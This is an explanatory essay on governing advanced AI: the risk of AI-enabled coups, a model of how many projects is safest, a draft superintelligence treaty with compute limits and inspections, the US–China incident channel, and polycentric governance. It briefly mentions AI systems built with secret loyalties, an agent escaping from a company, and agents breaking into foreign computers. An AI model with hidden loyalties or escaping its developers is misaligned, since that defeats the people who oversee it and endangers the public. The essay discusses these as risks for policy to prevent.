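Having several AI projects instead of one would make it harder for a single group to control advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a few people could use the technology to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do so.

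Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

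Loyal AI could also solve the succession problem that Caplan thought had weakened past tyrannies. Party officials lost their faith, but an AI designed to follow a dead leader's instructions might keep following them.

Caplan doubted that one country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to take over the world. The current AI race between the United States and China gives him some support. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, who thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A joint project that forbade all competitors would remove the protection that rivals provide.

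In a simple model, adding AI projects raises the risk of an accident but lowers the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. Suppose each of *n* projects has an annual accident risk of *a*, and the annual risk of a seizure of power is *s*/*n*, because rivals can resist. The total annual risk is roughly *na* + *s*/*n*. If *a* is 0.5 per cent and *s* is 4.5 per cent, the total is 5 per cent with one project, 3 per cent with three and 5 per cent again with nine.

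Racing changes the result, since it gives every developer a reason to take shortcuts. If competition quadrupled each project's accident risk, the total risk would be 6.25 per cent with two projects and 7.5 per cent with three, compared with 5 per cent for a single project. With these figures, a single project is safest once racing makes each developer more than about 2.75 times as likely to have an accident, but nobody has measured how much racing raises that risk. In the model, projects count as separate only if they answer to different people, so three companies controlled by one president would count as one project.

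Some safeguards against seizures of power would work with any number of projects. Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A joint project could let any member government pause its work but require several to approve a military use. Getting those approvals would be slow, but the requirement would stop one leader from ordering military use alone.

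### A treaty against superintelligence

A treaty could instead forbid everyone from building superintelligent AI, so that no one would have a monopoly on it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, published a detailed draft of such a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the original FRONTIER Act. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

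At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit, but about 1,000 could reach it in a month. Those 1,000 chips would use roughly 1.4 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a thousand American homes. So inspectors would have to find fairly small sites as well as giant data centres, probably by tracking chips from the few factories that make them.

The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year, the limit would have to drop to about 3 × 10^22 after five years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a useful precedent because its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds even those who voted against it.

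Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's inspectors, so an international team would have to do at least part of the checking. A global citizens' assembly might witness the results, but it could not find hidden chips. Discovering what the chips are computing is harder than counting them and could expose commercial or military secrets.

Somebody must then decide whether a country has broken the treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over atomic energy, and insisted that no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto, and the plan failed. Decisions about nuclear safeguards have since been slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site in August 2002, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's board did not report Iran to the Security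 Council until February 2006.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster rule for inspections. Any member can demand one at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected country must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors could be inside a suspected data centre within about a week, in time to interrupt a month-long training run if they heard about it early enough. But no country has used this power since the convention came into force in 1997. Governments may fear raising a false alarm or facing a similar demand from a rival.

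A coalition that found a breach would also have to stop it. It could cut off a small country's supply of chips, but sanctions might take months to hurt a country that already had enough chips. Attacking a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. For those two countries, a treaty would mostly provide the kind of assurance that Landemore and Tang want, and some time to respond if the other side broke the limit.

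### The American–Chinese channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, both much smaller steps than creating a world authority. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not even use the same name for the subject. The American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

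A channel shortens only the reporting stage, and a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share. He thought an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

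If governments had only a channel for messages, China might have waited as long as Australia did to hear about something like the Medicare break-in. The channel would be more useful once an attack was visible and each government suspected the other. A quick message that an agent had escaped from a company could prevent retaliation if the other side believed it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Before the trip, Bessent had said the two countries would share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that officials had yet to settle how the incident channel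 would work.

At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A government with that policy will not sign a ban on it. McGuire thought the results in September were already close to the most the two countries' relationship could support.

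### Overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that many communities had protected shared resources without a central ruler or private owners. Users watched one another, and penalties started small and grew for people who kept breaking the rules. Ostrom favoured "polycentric" governance, in which many independent authorities of different sizes overlap. She applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and companies need not wait for a global treaty before acting.

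Overlapping authorities are a good defence against tyranny and, as with national regulators, against capture. They also let people compare the results of different rules, and they make problems easier to detect, because only one observer has to notice. For example, outsiders repeatedly found activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had missed or had not disclosed.

Prevention is harder with many separate authorities because every one of them has to succeed. If each of 195 countries had a 99 per cent chance of stopping anyone on its territory from releasing a civilisation-ending virus, the chance that they would all succeed would be about 14 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would still be only about 82 per cent. A fishing village can survive one member who takes too many fish and can fine him before he does it again, but a small penalty for a first offence is useless if that offence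 ends civilisation.

This weakness matters less if the dangerous technology depends on something scarce. A country that refuses to limit AI still needs advanced chips, so the few countries that control their production could restrain it without governing the world. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and their supply chains, Asianet Newsable reports. The partners included Japan, South Korea and Britain, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. A group that included both could refuse to supply anyone who rejected inspections.

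Controlling supplies would not work against a bomb made of glass and metal, but it could work against some biological weapons. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone who wants one. The countries that produce the machines could agree to this, but they would have to do so before other countries learned to build their own.
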